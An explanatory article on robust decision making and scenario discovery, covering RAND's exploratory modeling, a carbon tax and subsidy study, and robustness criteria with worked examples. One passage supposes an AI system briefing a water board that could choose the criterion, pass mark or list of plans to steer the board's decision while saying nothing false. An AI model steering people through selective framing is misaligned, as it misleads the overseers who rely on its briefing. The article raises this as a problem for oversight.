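# Robust decision making and scenario discovery under deep uncertainty

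## Deep uncertainty and planning without a forecast

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for testing plans when decision makers have no forecast they trust. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit policy research organization in the United States, developed it during the 1990s and early 2000s. An analyst runs a computer model of a plan's consequences hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions to find the conditions in which the plan fails. Each run tests the plan in one future, which is a complete set of values for the model's uncertain inputs, and all the futures together form the ensemble. Scenario discovery, a statistical search through the finished runs, then summarizes the conditions for failure in a short statement called a failure scenario, such as "the plan fails if demand is high and supply falls". Planners use the failure scenario to fix the plan or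 to decide that they can accept the risk.

RDM is one of a family of methods called decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), which planners have applied to water supply, flood protection, climate policy and defense.

### What makes uncertainty deep

RAND's page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* currently defines uncertainty as deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the main forces in a system affect one another, the probabilities of the model's inputs, or the value to place on different outcomes. A city deciding how high to build a sea wall may face all three. Its engineers have rival models of melting ice, nobody can give defensible probabilities for the sea level in 2100, and residents disagree about how much shoreline to give up for each house the wall protects.

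Ordinary risk differs from deep uncertainty. Davis (2012), reviewing two decades of RAND's work on defense planning, uses the term "normal uncertainty" for cases in which people understand the phenomenon and know how to value the outcomes, as when a poker player calculates the odds of a hand. In *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper, Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014) give the example of a car crash, whose likelihood anyone can calculate from ample records. No such records exist for land use or global economic growth several decades ahead. Kalra and colleagues trace the distinction to the economist Frank Knight, who separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel summarize Knight's definition of risk as the part of the unknowable that people can calculate and therefore control.

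Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty concerns only whether anyone can calculate the odds, while the modern definition of deep uncertainty also covers disputes over models and values. Because that definition includes what people "cannot agree" on, a committee of confident experts with different forecasts faces deep uncertainty even if no member feels uncertain.

The World Bank paper gives two examples of forecasts whose stated margins of error were wrong. In the 1970s, forecasters projected US energy use to the year 2000 from a century of data in which energy consumption rose in a straight line with national income. They put ranges around their projections, but nearly all were still far too high because their model relied on a relationship that broke when the 1973 oil shock set off gains in efficiency. In the second example, economists misjudged the probabilities. The ranges they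 gave in a yearly Federal Reserve survey should have contained the next year's growth nine times in ten, but over 18 years the true figure fell outside the range six times, about three times as often as it should have. Both examples were chosen to make a point, and the economists were still right in most years.

Waiting for better science may not help. Walker and colleagues point out that new knowledge can increase uncertainty by revealing previously unknown processes, and Kalra and colleagues expect this to happen with some questions about the regional effects of climate change.

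### Two orders of work

In most formal planning, the parties first agree on assumptions, either a forecast or a set of probabilities, and then rank the options against them. RAND calls this "predict-then-act", and Kalra and colleagues call it "agree-on-assumptions". Kalra and colleagues propose the reverse order, which they call "agree-on-decisions". The parties start with the options, test each under many different assumptions, and only then seek agreement.

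One example is a choice between mobile and centralized clinics for vaccinating children, judged by cost per vaccination. In the traditional order, analysts first fix assumptions about where people live, what travel costs them and which roads are safe. They then calculate one cost for each option, pick the cheaper, and check which assumptions most affect the result. In the reverse order, they calculate the cost of both options under a wide range of conditions and look for the one that is cheaper in most of them. Both orders use the same measure of success, so an agency can switch without giving up cost-benefit analysis or any other criterion it already uses.

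There are political and practical arguments against agreeing on assumptions first. A party that dislikes the likely answer has reason to fight over the inputs, which can cause gridlock or a biased forecast. A plan tuned to one forecast may also do badly if the forecast is wrong. For example, a dike can turn out too low or needlessly high. It can also draw new housing onto the land behind it, so that a larger rise in sea level than expected does more damage than if nobody had built the dike.

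Davis objects to a milder version of the same habit, in which analysts show a policymaker their key assumptions, get agreement, and then present best-estimate results. Analysts often do this, but Davis considers it inadequate even when the policymaker finds every assumption reasonable, because the policymaker still doesn't learn what happens if one of them is wrong. If two strategies both succeed in the standard case, but one also succeeds over a much larger range of conditions, a best-estimate analysis would show them as equals.

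Conventional sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes one input at a time, catches some of this. But a plan that can handle either high demand or low supply may still fail when both occur together. Exploratory analysis, as Davis describes it, therefore varies all the inputs at once and often gives no baseline case special status.

The reverse order still requires somebody to choose the model, the range of futures to test and the definition of failure, and the parties can disagree about those choices too. When one plan does better in some futures and another does better in others, planners also need a robustness criterion, which is a rule for ranking plans without a single agreed set of probabilities. Where good probabilities exist, as for car insurance, the traditional order is simpler and gives a definite answer.

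### The trouble with combat models

The ideas behind RDM grew out of RAND's military work. Davis traces exploratory analysis to the "multiscenario analysis" that he and a colleague, Winnefeld, described in 1983, when RAND was building large simulations of war between the superpowers. Computers at the time were too weak to develop the idea far. Meanwhile, people inside and outside RAND were arguing over whether such simulations should be trusted at all.

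Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, defined a "bad model" as one that looks realistic enough to the analyst but that the data either contradict or neither support nor contradict. Hodges judged the central models of combat to be almost entirely unvalidated, and thought that most of them always would be. They could still be useful if analysts were clear about the logic. One legitimate use is an argument from a favorable case. JANUS, a combat simulation in use at RAND, assumes that a proposed weapon works as advertised and that nothing goes wrong by accident, so simulated conditions favor the weapon more than real ones would. Because analysts know the model errs in this direction, the army has grounds to reject an exotic weapon that does poorly in the simulation, but learns little if the weapon does well.

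Hodges was equally critical of the popular claim that models give "insight". He argued that a bad model shows only the assertions built into it, and that people gain insight about the world when a result surprises them and they investigate whether it is true.

A year later, Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, sought to explain why large policy simulations fail. He tells a fictional story in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff commission a combat simulation that includes everything. It grows to several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs, and outsiders must rely on a "priesthood" of people who understand the program. Eventually it becomes too unwieldy to use, and work begins on a successor. Critics of real models had blamed their size or the poor software tools behind them. Bankes responds that digital wind tunnels and simulations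 of nuclear explosions work very well, though they are also enormous and some are written in old programming languages. He attributes their success to the fact that engineers can check them against experiments, which is impossible for a model of World War III.

Bankes drew from this a distinction between two uses of models, which he developed in a better-known article, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). A consolidative model combines established knowledge into a substitute for the real system that can be used to predict its behavior. An exploratory model is used to work out the consequences of different assumptions, and each run is an experiment on those assumptions rather than a prediction. When no model can be shown to be the true one, analysts have no reason to rely on only one, and the spread of results across many models and inputs becomes the main finding rather than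 an appendix.

*Validation of exploratory modeling*, a related RAND paper, argues that researchers who cannot validate a model must still validate their research strategy: the ensemble they define, the way they sample from it, and the logic that leads from the runs to the conclusions. Bankes argued that a computer should serve as a "dynamic blackboard" for working out details, and that the final argument should persuade people who inspect it without the computer. Bankes called persuasion by the output of a black box "superstitious behavior".

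### Assumptions that hold up a plan

Another group at RAND reached a similar position with almost no computing. The US Army had asked for help with Army 21, an exercise to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead, and the usual practice of extending current trends worked badly that far out. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting from the assumptions beneath the Army's existing plans, which the Army could know. The end of the Cold War then made even short-term military planning uncertain and widened the method's appeal.

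Assumption-Based Planning has five steps. Planners first list the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. They then identify which of these could plausibly fail within the planning period. For each vulnerable assumption, they define signposts, which are observable events or trends that show it is starting to fail; shaping actions, which influence whether it fails; and hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case it does. The last three steps can be done in any order. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), calls the most important assumptions "load-bearing".

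A water utility's plan might assume that a neighboring district will keep selling it water. A signpost might be the neighbor's reservoirs falling below a set level two years in a row. Signing a long contract would be a shaping action, and buying land for a treatment plant would be a hedge.

Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works, and that following one plan over the years would not prove it either without a competing plan for comparison. They settled for asking whether planners found the method useful, and by that measure they called it a success. This test is weak because planners can like a method that does not improve their plans. The method also depends on someone thinking of the assumption that will fail.

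Simulation let planners search for such breaking points more systematically. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) combined these approaches and applied them to sustainable development. It proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests across a vast range of futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Scenario discovery followed within a few years, and Davis credits that work to Groves, Lempert and Bryant. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) names decision analysis, Assumption-Based Planning, scenarios and exploratory modeling as the four ingredients of RDM. Assumption-Based Planning contributes the practice of starting from a plan and looking for what would make it fail, and exploratory modeling supplies the thousands of simulation runs.

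### Related methods

Other researchers built methods on the same premise, and the handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) collects several of them. Planners who use dynamic adaptive policy pathways map possible sequences of actions, marking the point at which each action will stop meeting its goals and the actions they could switch to then. An analyst using info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before the plan misses a minimum requirement.

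Decision scaling comes from water engineering. The analyst first finds which changes in climate would make a water system fail, then consults climate projections to judge how plausible those changes are. Many-objective RDM adds an initial automated search for candidate plans with different trade-offs among several goals, so that the stress tests are not limited to the few plans people proposed.

### Briefing people on a plan they cannot check

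Suppose a regional water agency asks an AI system for a 30-year investment plan. The system builds a simulation of the region, compares thousands of options and recommends postponing a reservoir in favor of recycling wastewater. The agency's board must vote on the plan. Its engineers can run the simulation, but to them it is still an opaque model, meaning one whose workings the people being briefed cannot follow or validate.

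The board could accept the recommendation on trust, reject it, or ask for a failure scenario, such as "the plan fails if demand grows by more than a third and river flow falls by a tenth". Board members know something about demand and rivers, so they can argue about whether such conditions are likely. Is that a sound way to brief people on a machine's result when they cannot check the model?

Expert review is already under strain in fields with far clearer answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The graders had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists'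 own solutions. Once these were corrected, the agent's answer was right in every case.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found similar faults in older tests. Of the 49 questions they kept from CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter problems written by specialists, 29 needed repair. Some of the mistakes they found across six benchmarks were trivial, such as a grading program that rejected a correct formula because it was written differently, so their audit is weaker evidence about the limits of human checkers. In both projects, experts could check an answer by redoing the calculation, but a water board has no such check for its plan, whose results will emerge over 30 years.

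RDM looks like a natural candidate because RAND designed it for models that nobody could validate, but that history does not settle whether it will work here. Bankes and Hodges worked with models that at least a few specialists could read, and Bankes wanted simpler ones that more people could read. The argument from JANUS held because analysts knew in which direction the simulation was biased, but the board's engineers do not know this about their own simulation. If it leaves out the way a long drought would ruin the region's groundwater, more runs will not reveal the omission, and the failure scenario may describe the simulation accurately but be wrong about the water supply.

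## How an analysis runs, shown on a climate policy study

A failure scenario is one product of a longer procedure, which RAND now divides into five steps. Decision makers and analysts first set out their goals, options and uncertainties, a step called framing. The analysts then run a model to evaluate each plan across many futures. In the vulnerability analysis they search the runs for the conditions under which a plan fails, and in the trade-off analysis they compare the plans in light of those conditions. Finally, they look for new futures that might overturn the findings and new plans that might do better. The cycle can then repeat. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) drew the cycle with four steps and treated the design of new plans as a return to the start.

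An early study of climate policy shows the procedure on a small scale. Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, asked whether a government that taxes carbon (the stick) should also subsidize low-emission energy technology (the carrot). Standard economics favors the tax alone, because if buyers still reject a technology when polluters have to pay for their damage, it is probably not worth its cost. The case for a subsidy depends on how much early buyers benefit other people by bringing down the price and showing how well the technology works. Nobody knew the size of those benefits, and estimates varied with people's politics.

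### Framing the choice

RAND analysts organize the framing step with a table known as XLRM, after the letters for its four parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the climate study |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties outside the decision makers' control | Future technology costs, the behavior of energy users, damage from climate change |
| L | Policy levers | A carbon tax and a technology subsidy |
| R | Relationships that link actions to outcomes | A simulation of energy users, economic growth and carbon emissions |
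| M | Measures of success | Chiefly the present value of world economic output from 1995 to 2045 |

The entries are choices that people can dispute. If economic output is the main measure, for example, a policy gets no credit for preventing harm that does not reduce output. *A New Decision Science for Complex Systems* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2015) therefore treats the framing as something the analysis may change, but leaves the final choice of plan to the decision makers.

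Robalino and Lempert compared three policies: the tax alone, the subsidy alone and a combination of both. Later accounts add a fourth, doing nothing. The policies follow rules that respond to events. The tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises by 5 percent a year, but it drops back to $100 if the world economy shrinks, as political pressure might require. The subsidy covers 40 percent of the cost of low-emission technology. Market share is the signpost for whether the subsidy has succeeded or failed, so the subsidy ends for good once the technology has half the market, or after 15 years if its share has not reached a fifth.

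The analysts set these numbers by searching for the best tax and the best subsidy in a single average future. They reported that this shortcut made little difference in preliminary runs. The combined policy simply joins the two, so a better-designed combination might have done even better.

The relationships came from an agent-based model, a program that simulates many separate decision makers and adds up the results of their choices. Each agent produces a share of the world's output and needs energy to do so. It chooses among a high-emission technology such as coal, a medium-emission one such as natural gas, and a low-emission one such as renewables or new nuclear power. The agent weighs each technology's expected performance against its cost, then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty that depends on the agent's aversion to risk.

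Two feedbacks make early users important. Agents do not know how well a new technology will suit them, so they ask a random sample of other agents who have tried it. The technology also gets cheaper as more agents adopt it, according to the formula

C(N) = C(0) × N^(−β)

where N is the number of units adopted so far, C(0) is the cost of the first unit and β is the strength of the effect. If β is 0.2, each doubling of N cuts the cost by about 13 percent. If β is zero, the cost never falls. A few bad experiences at the beginning can delay a good technology for years, because the agents who would have bought it hear discouraging reports and the price stays high.

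### Building the ensemble

The model has more than 40 inputs, and later accounts describe 30 of them as uncertain. Robalino and Lempert took the ranges for some inputs from published research and chose other ranges to represent different degrees of uncertainty. They then kept only the sets of inputs whose results met three constraints. The model had to reproduce the market shares of energy technologies in 1995. It also had to match current carbon emissions, energy use per unit of output, and carbon emissions per unit of energy. Finally, no new technology could go from 1 to 50 percent of the market in less than 20 years. Even a 20-year rise would be faster than any on record for an energy technology.

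They used a genetic algorithm to find acceptable sets of inputs. It scores a batch of trial inputs, then makes the next batch by mixing and slightly altering the best ones. The search produced 1,611 futures. The constraints excluded some combinations of individually acceptable values. For example, no future had both very fast learning among agents and very steep cost reductions.

Some of the 1,611 futures seem to start from a mix of coal and gas that never existed, although later accounts describe all of them as reproducing the history of 1950 to 2000. In the original summary of the ensemble, high-emission technology has an average market share of 70 percent in 1995, but its share in individual futures ranges from zero to 100 percent. The low-emission share stays between zero and 9 percent.

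The futures spread much further apart after 1995. In 2045, annual emissions range from 3.4 billion to 91.5 billion tons of carbon, with an average of about 18 billion. Later accounts put the difference at up to tenfold, though the highest figure here is almost 27 times the lowest. Robalino and Lempert argued that a more detailed model need not narrow the range. Unless history is completely deterministic, even a perfect model would have to generate many possible pasts, only one of which happened, and many possible futures.

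### Finding where the tax wins

A standard RDM analysis today runs every plan in every future. Robalino and Lempert considered this impractical, partly because it would take too long but mainly because nobody could interpret results across about 15 dimensions. So they first had to decide which inputs to focus on.

They used the 1,611 futures to estimate how each input, alone and in pairs, changed the chance that low-emission technology would hold more than 20 percent of the market in 2045. They settled on four inputs that govern how technology spreads:

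- how quickly the low-emission technology gets cheaper as more people use it
- how many other users each agent consults
- how averse agents are to risk
- how much agents differ in their preferences

The analysts chose the severity of climate damage as the fifth. They used judgment in selecting the five, leaving out the average weight that agents give to performance over cost even though it had one of the clearest statistical effects.

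They then ran the policies over a grid of values for these five inputs and held all the others at their averages. For each point they calculated regret, which here means how much less the world economy produced than under the best of the policies. Agents consult one another at random, so the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, and each point needed repeated runs. Lempert and colleagues describe a later and much larger study of carbon pricing that tested nine policies in 6,000 futures with 50 repetitions each, or 2.7 million runs.

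The subsidy alone was never a good response to climate change. The tax alone did best when agents were alike, they learned little from one another and the price of new technology fell little. As agents' preferences became more varied, the combined tax and subsidy quickly did better than the tax alone. A varied population includes some people already inclined to try the new technology. The subsidy persuades many of them to buy it, which lowers the price and gives everyone else more information. A tax raises costs for all users, including those who strongly dislike the new technology.

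Risk aversion had a less regular effect. The combination did better when risk aversion was low or high, and the tax did better in between. When agents do not mind risk, the technology would spread without a subsidy, and the subsidy speeds this up cheaply. When they are very cautious, the subsidy costs more but may be needed to get the technology started.

Robalino and Lempert found that the combined policy performs worse than a tax alone if early adoption does little for other people and climate damage is low. These conditions are effectively a failure scenario, though not named as one, with failure defined as performing worse than the tax. They identified the conditions by studying graphs because PRIM, the algorithm that many later RDM studies use for this step, was not yet part of the method.

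### Weighing the two policies

A policymaker still has to decide how seriously to take the conditions that favor the tax. Robalino and Lempert asked what a person would have to believe to prefer one policy over the other, instead of estimating the probability of those conditions.

The study plots the results on a map, with the probability that early adoption has large benefits for others on one axis and the probability of high climate damage on the other. The tax alone performs better in the corner where both probabilities are low, and the combination performs better everywhere else. Policymakers would prefer the combination if they saw even about a one-in-three chance (1:2 odds) that the wider benefits matter.

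The threshold can be lower than one half because omitting a useful subsidy can do more harm than adding a useless one. Suppose that adding a useless subsidy loses 1 unit of output, while omitting a useful one loses 2. If p is the probability that the subsidy is useful, the two policies have the same expected loss when 2p = 1 − p, so the threshold is one third. These losses are invented, but in the study, too, the combination was only slightly worse than the tax in the cases where it lost, while the tax often lost by more.

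To fit the map on a page, the analysts merged the four inputs about technology into a single index with six levels, from 0 (all four at their lowest values) to 5 (all four at their highest). The index leaves out mixed cases, such as worlds in which agents learn quickly but prices do not fall, and it hides the irregular effect of risk aversion. The analysts also gave equal weight to levels 1 through 5 when calculating the odds, so someone who expects the benefits to be real but mild would need to weight the levels differently.

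The model's numbers were also hard to compare with real-world data. Robalino and Lempert found that a β of about 0.1 could justify the subsidy if agents were varied and risk-averse. That is one sixth of the published estimate for natural gas turbines, so the condition looks easy to meet. But they had no comparable data on how people learn about technologies from one another, and they called their treatment of learning "almost certainly a poor representation" of real networks.

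### The search for counterexamples

The map varied five inputs over a grid and held every other input at its average. A different value for one of those other inputs might have reversed the ranking, and the map would not have shown it. Robalino and Lempert therefore finished with what they called a back search.

The analysts let all the uncertain inputs vary again and used another genetic algorithm to look for futures in which the tax alone beat the combination. They deliberately searched only for cases against their conclusion, so they could check whether each was a real exception. The search ran while they were writing the paper and examined roughly 5,000 points.

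The original paper reports several cases in which the tax alone won, although later retellings say the search found no plausible counterexamples. The tax won when agents did not learn from one another at all, and when they learned only a little and had identical preferences. These cases match the corner of the map where the tax was already ahead. But the tax also won when higher energy costs had no effect on economic growth, and that effect was not among the five inputs. A possible reason, based on the model's growth equation, is that the tax then cuts emissions at no cost, while a subsidy may still cost something. The case is arguably unlikely, because zero was at the very edge of the range that the analysts had taken from published estimates, but it was still allowed under their own rules.

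At some other points, usually where agents could switch technologies cheaply, results varied so much from run to run that the analysts could not tell which policy was better. Those points neither support nor contradict the conclusion.

Robalino and Lempert wrote that the search could not guarantee the absence of counterexamples, but they reasonably considered it strong evidence that they had interpreted the model fairly. Testing every combination of just two values for each of the 15 inputs would take 32,768 points, so 5,000 points leave most of the space unvisited. A genetic algorithm concentrates on areas that look likely to contain exceptions instead of sampling at random. This makes it better at finding large regions of exceptions, but it gives no measure of how many small ones it missed. If 5,000 random points had included no exceptions, one could say with 95 percent confidence that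 exceptions filled less than about 0.06 percent of the space.

The search also used the same equations at every point, and changing an equation can matter as much as changing an input. In an earlier version of the model, Robalino and Lempert had linked climate damage to each year's emissions instead of the total carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and the results were less favorable to the combination. They learned this by building both versions, since no search over the later model's inputs could have revealed it.

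Anyone who can run a model can search it for counterexamples, so the engineers at the water agency could check a failure scenario against a simulation they do not understand.

### A demonstration without decision makers

Lempert and colleagues offer the study as a template for drawing policy conclusions from exploratory models. The study supports that modest claim, because it used a model with dozens of uncertain inputs and a huge range of possible outcomes to reach a conclusion that a legislator could understand and dispute. Robalino and Lempert also acknowledged that their crude model could support only general recommendations. It could not show whether a government's existing subsidies were the right kind or size.

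People who repeat a short conclusion can drop its conditions. The subtitle of *Combining the Carrot and the Stick*, a brief article by Lempert, Bernstein and Robalino, calls the combination "The Best Policy Approach to Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions" and leaves out the corner of the map where the tax alone does better.

The study also lacked features that researchers in the field now consider central. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) emphasizes using several models and having experts develop solutions with the people affected. The published analysis of carrots and sticks used one model, and it does not describe policymakers helping to frame the analysis or revising a plan after seeing the map. Robalino and Lempert also did not test whether officials who saw the map chose better policies than officials who received an ordinary forecast.

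## Theory: what counts as a robust plan

Robalino and Lempert judged each climate policy by its regret, which is how far it fell short of the best policy available in the same future. They could have used another robustness criterion. Each criterion reduces a plan's results across many futures to a single number, and two criteria can rank the same plans in opposite orders even when applied to the same results.

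### Three plans under five criteria

Suppose engineers at the water agency score three plans from 0 to 10 in each of four futures, the last of which is a long drought. The scores are invented.

| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 (drought) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Let f(x, s) be the score of plan x in future s. Five common criteria give these results:

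| Criterion | Number given to plan x | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | lowest f(x, s) over all s | 1 | 5 | 3 | B |
| Minimax regret | highest value over all s of [best score in s − f(x, s)]; the smallest number wins | 4 | 5 | 3 | C |
| Hurwicz, with w = 0.5 | w × highest f(x, s) + (1 − w) × lowest f(x, s) | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | A |
| Laplace | sum of f(x, s) over all s, divided by the number of futures | 7.75 | 5 | 6 | A |
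| Satisficing, pass mark 5 | share of futures with f(x, s) ≥ 5 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 | B |
| Satisficing, pass mark 8 | share of futures with f(x, s) ≥ 8 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | A |

In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) break every criterion down into three choices: whether to convert the raw scores into regrets or pass/fail results, which futures to count, and how to combine the remaining numbers.

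Abraham Wald proposed maximin in the 1940s. The planner assumes that each plan will meet the future that hurts it most, and therefore compares only the worst scores. This gives a guarantee, since plan B scores 5 whatever happens, but it can be extremely cautious. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, describes a person who may open one of several envelopes. One contains 201 or 202 Australian dollars. Another may contain 500 million dollars or smaller sums, down to 2 dollars. A follower of maximin opens the first because its worst outcome is better.

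Leonard Savage's minimax regret, from 1951, also judges a plan by its worst case, but it measures regret, which is how far the plan's score falls below the best available score in the same future. The best available scores in the four futures are 10, 10, 10 and 5. A's regrets are 0, 0, 0 and 4, B's are 5, 5, 5 and 0, and C's are 3, 3, 3 and 2. C wins because its largest regret, 3, is smaller than A's 4 or B's 5. This criterion suits a planner who fears wasting money on unneeded protection as well as running out of water.

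The Hurwicz rule mixes the best and worst scores, and the planner sets the weight w according to how optimistic they feel. In the table, B ranks first when w is below 4/9 and A when it is above. C never ranks first. Laplace's rule is older and simpler. If the planner has no reason to think one future more likely than another, they treat all futures as equally likely and average the scores.

### Where to set the pass mark

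RDM analysts mostly count the futures in which a plan does well enough. Lempert traces this practice to the domain criterion that Starr proposed in the 1960s, but researchers now use that name for two different calculations. Starr's planner considers every possible way of assigning probabilities to the futures, gives each assignment equal weight, and picks the plan with the highest expected score under the largest share of assignments. In the table, A comes first under about 91 percent of the assignments, B under the other 9 percent, and C under none.

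McPhail and colleagues use the name for the share of futures in which a plan reaches a pass mark. This is a form of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for seeking a good-enough result instead of the best one.

The result can depend heavily on the pass mark. At 5, B wins because it passes everywhere. At 6 or 7, B never passes, and A and C tie. At 8, only A passes. McPhail and colleagues associate a higher pass mark with greater caution, but here raising the mark favors the plan that does worst in a drought. The count also doesn't reflect how badly a plan fails. With a pass mark of 5, A would get the same result if its drought score were 4.9 instead of 1.

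A planner can also apply the pass mark to regret. In their 2003 book, Lempert, Popper and Bankes defined a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures. If "small" means 3 points or less, C passes in all four futures, A in three and B in one. In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RDM literature on how small the regret must be, and presumed that decision makers set that limit themselves.

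### How the list of plans changes the winner

Regret depends on which other plans are available. Suppose the board drops B because it costs too much. The best remaining score in a drought is C's 3, so A's regret there falls from 4 to 2. C's largest regret is still 3, so minimax regret now favors A over C, even though the two plans and the outlook for rain have not changed.

Analysts can measure regret in percentages instead of points, an approach that Weber (2023) develops. With B on the list, A achieves 20 percent of the best possible score in a drought, while C achieves at least 60 percent in every future. Without B, A's lowest figure is 33 percent and C's is 70 percent. C is the better choice by this measure in both cases, so when B is excluded, the choice between A and C depends on whether the analyst measures regret as a difference or a ratio.

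The problem grows when a computer generates the options. A search through thousands of plans will find some that perform very well in one rare future and badly elsewhere. Nobody would adopt them, but each raises the regret of every other plan in that future and may change which serious candidate ranks first.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare the problem to an election, treating each possible assignment of probabilities as a voter. Under Starr's original criterion, each voter names one favorite. If 60 percent favor combining a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40 percent favor the tax alone, the combination wins. But if the options include two versions of the combination, its supporters may split evenly, with 30 percent for each, and the tax wins. Planners can divide almost any policy into variants, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice about what counts as a separate option.

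Satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter may support every acceptable candidate, so similar candidates do not take votes from one another. Similar plans avoid this problem only if the pass mark is fixed, such as a minimum amount of water per household. If "acceptable" means "close to the best option available", adding or removing a plan can change how the others rank. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed mark over the regret measure that RDM researchers usually prefer.

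Lempert, Popper and Bankes used regret because decision makers want strategies that will not look foolish later beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this matters less than a stable ranking, especially when the aim is to avoid catastrophe. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no policy could have prevented it, yet every policy would then have zero regret. Their argument is strongest where a minimum standard already exists, as it often does for drinking water. Where none exists, someone has to invent one, and the table shows how much depends on it.

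An AI system briefing the water board could truthfully report that B is the only plan that never scores below 5, that C is never more than 3 points behind the best plan, or that A has the highest average. Each statement favors a different plan, so whoever sets the criterion, the pass mark and the list of plans can change the board's decision without saying anything false. The board could fix the pass mark before it sees any results, but it might then pick a standard that no affordable plan can meet.

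### How often the criteria disagree

The three invented plans are easy to tell apart because they trade drought protection against performance in other years. If one plan beats another in every future, all five criteria rank it at least as high. The practical question is how often real plans differ enough for the choice of criterion to matter.

McPhail and colleagues tested ten criteria on three planning problems. The first was the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, with 72 plans and 125 futures. The second, with 19 operating policies and 28 futures, was Lake Como in Italy, whose operator must store water for irrigation but leave room for floods. The third was the Waas, a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine delta, with 11 long-term flood plans and 3,000 futures. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two criteria ranked the plans in the same order. The table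 gives the percentage of pairs on which the two criteria agreed.

| Criteria compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, flood damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace and minimax regret | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Laplace and Hurwicz | 90 | 95 | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Laplace and maximin | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Minimax regret and maximin | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |

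The classic criteria mostly agreed. The large exception was maximin in Adelaide, where many plans met demand in no year of the worst future. These plans all scored zero under maximin, so much of the disagreement came from ties rather than opposite rankings.

Less familiar criteria disagreed more. One adds up how far a plan falls below its own median result in the worse half of futures, so a consistently mediocre plan like B can do well on it. For irrigation from Lake Como, this criterion agreed with minimax regret on only 6 percent of pairs.

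These figures are limited evidence about RDM because the ten criteria did not include the share of futures in which a plan meets a pass mark. Two criteria can also agree on most pairs of plans and still choose different winners. Adelaide's 72 plans form 2,556 pairs, so two criteria that agree on 95 percent of them still disagree on more than 100, and the best plan could be in one of those.

Two members of the team, Giuliani and Castelletti, had earlier compared the classic criteria at Lake Como. According to McPhail and colleagues, the two found that analysts can underestimate how well the system will perform if they choose a criterion that does not match the decision maker's real attitude to risk. But McPhail and colleagues also cite Lempert and Collins (2007), who got similar results from expected value, a precautionary rule and a regret-based form of RDM.

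Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, compared ways of generating plans, sampling futures and measuring robustness, including pass marks, for urban water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. Different methods led to substantially different choices of plan. They recommended setting pass marks on several outcomes at once, after careful discussion with the people affected. A plan must then meet every requirement, so a good result on cost cannot make up for a poor one on reliability.

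That approach is harder when the people affected need different things. Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests*, studied hundreds of water users in the part of the Upper Colorado River Basin within the state of Colorado. They tried many definitions of failure, varying how large a shortage a user would accept and how often. Robustness varied greatly between users, and also with the definition applied to a single user. The conditions that caused failure changed as well. A farmer who can tolerate a small shortage every few years and a town that cannot may therefore need different failure scenarios, drawn from the same simulation runs.

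Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016, *How robust is a robust policy?*) compared five robustness criteria on European energy policy and advised analysts to use several. They found it especially useful to report a policy's average result separately from how much its results vary. This gives decision makers more to read, but a single score would hide the trade-off between the two.

### Does counting futures assign probabilities?

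Bayesians hold that a rational planner expresses uncertainty as probabilities and chooses the plan with the highest expected value. They can object that anyone who counts futures has already assigned probabilities without admitting it. A planner who prefers a plan because it passes in 90 percent of futures rather than 70 percent is treating those futures as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta accepted this in an early paper on robust planning (1972). Their measure equals Laplace's average when each acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0.

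The hidden weights can determine which plan ranks first. Suppose the modelers split the drought into four futures with droughts of different lengths, and each plan's score is the same in all four. The ensemble now has seven futures, and B has the highest average, at 5 against about 4.9 for A and 4.7 for C, even though the river is no more likely to run dry than before.

A Bayesian would state the weight openly. If p is the probability of drought, the expected scores are:

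- A: 10 − 9p
- B: 5
- C: 7 − 4p

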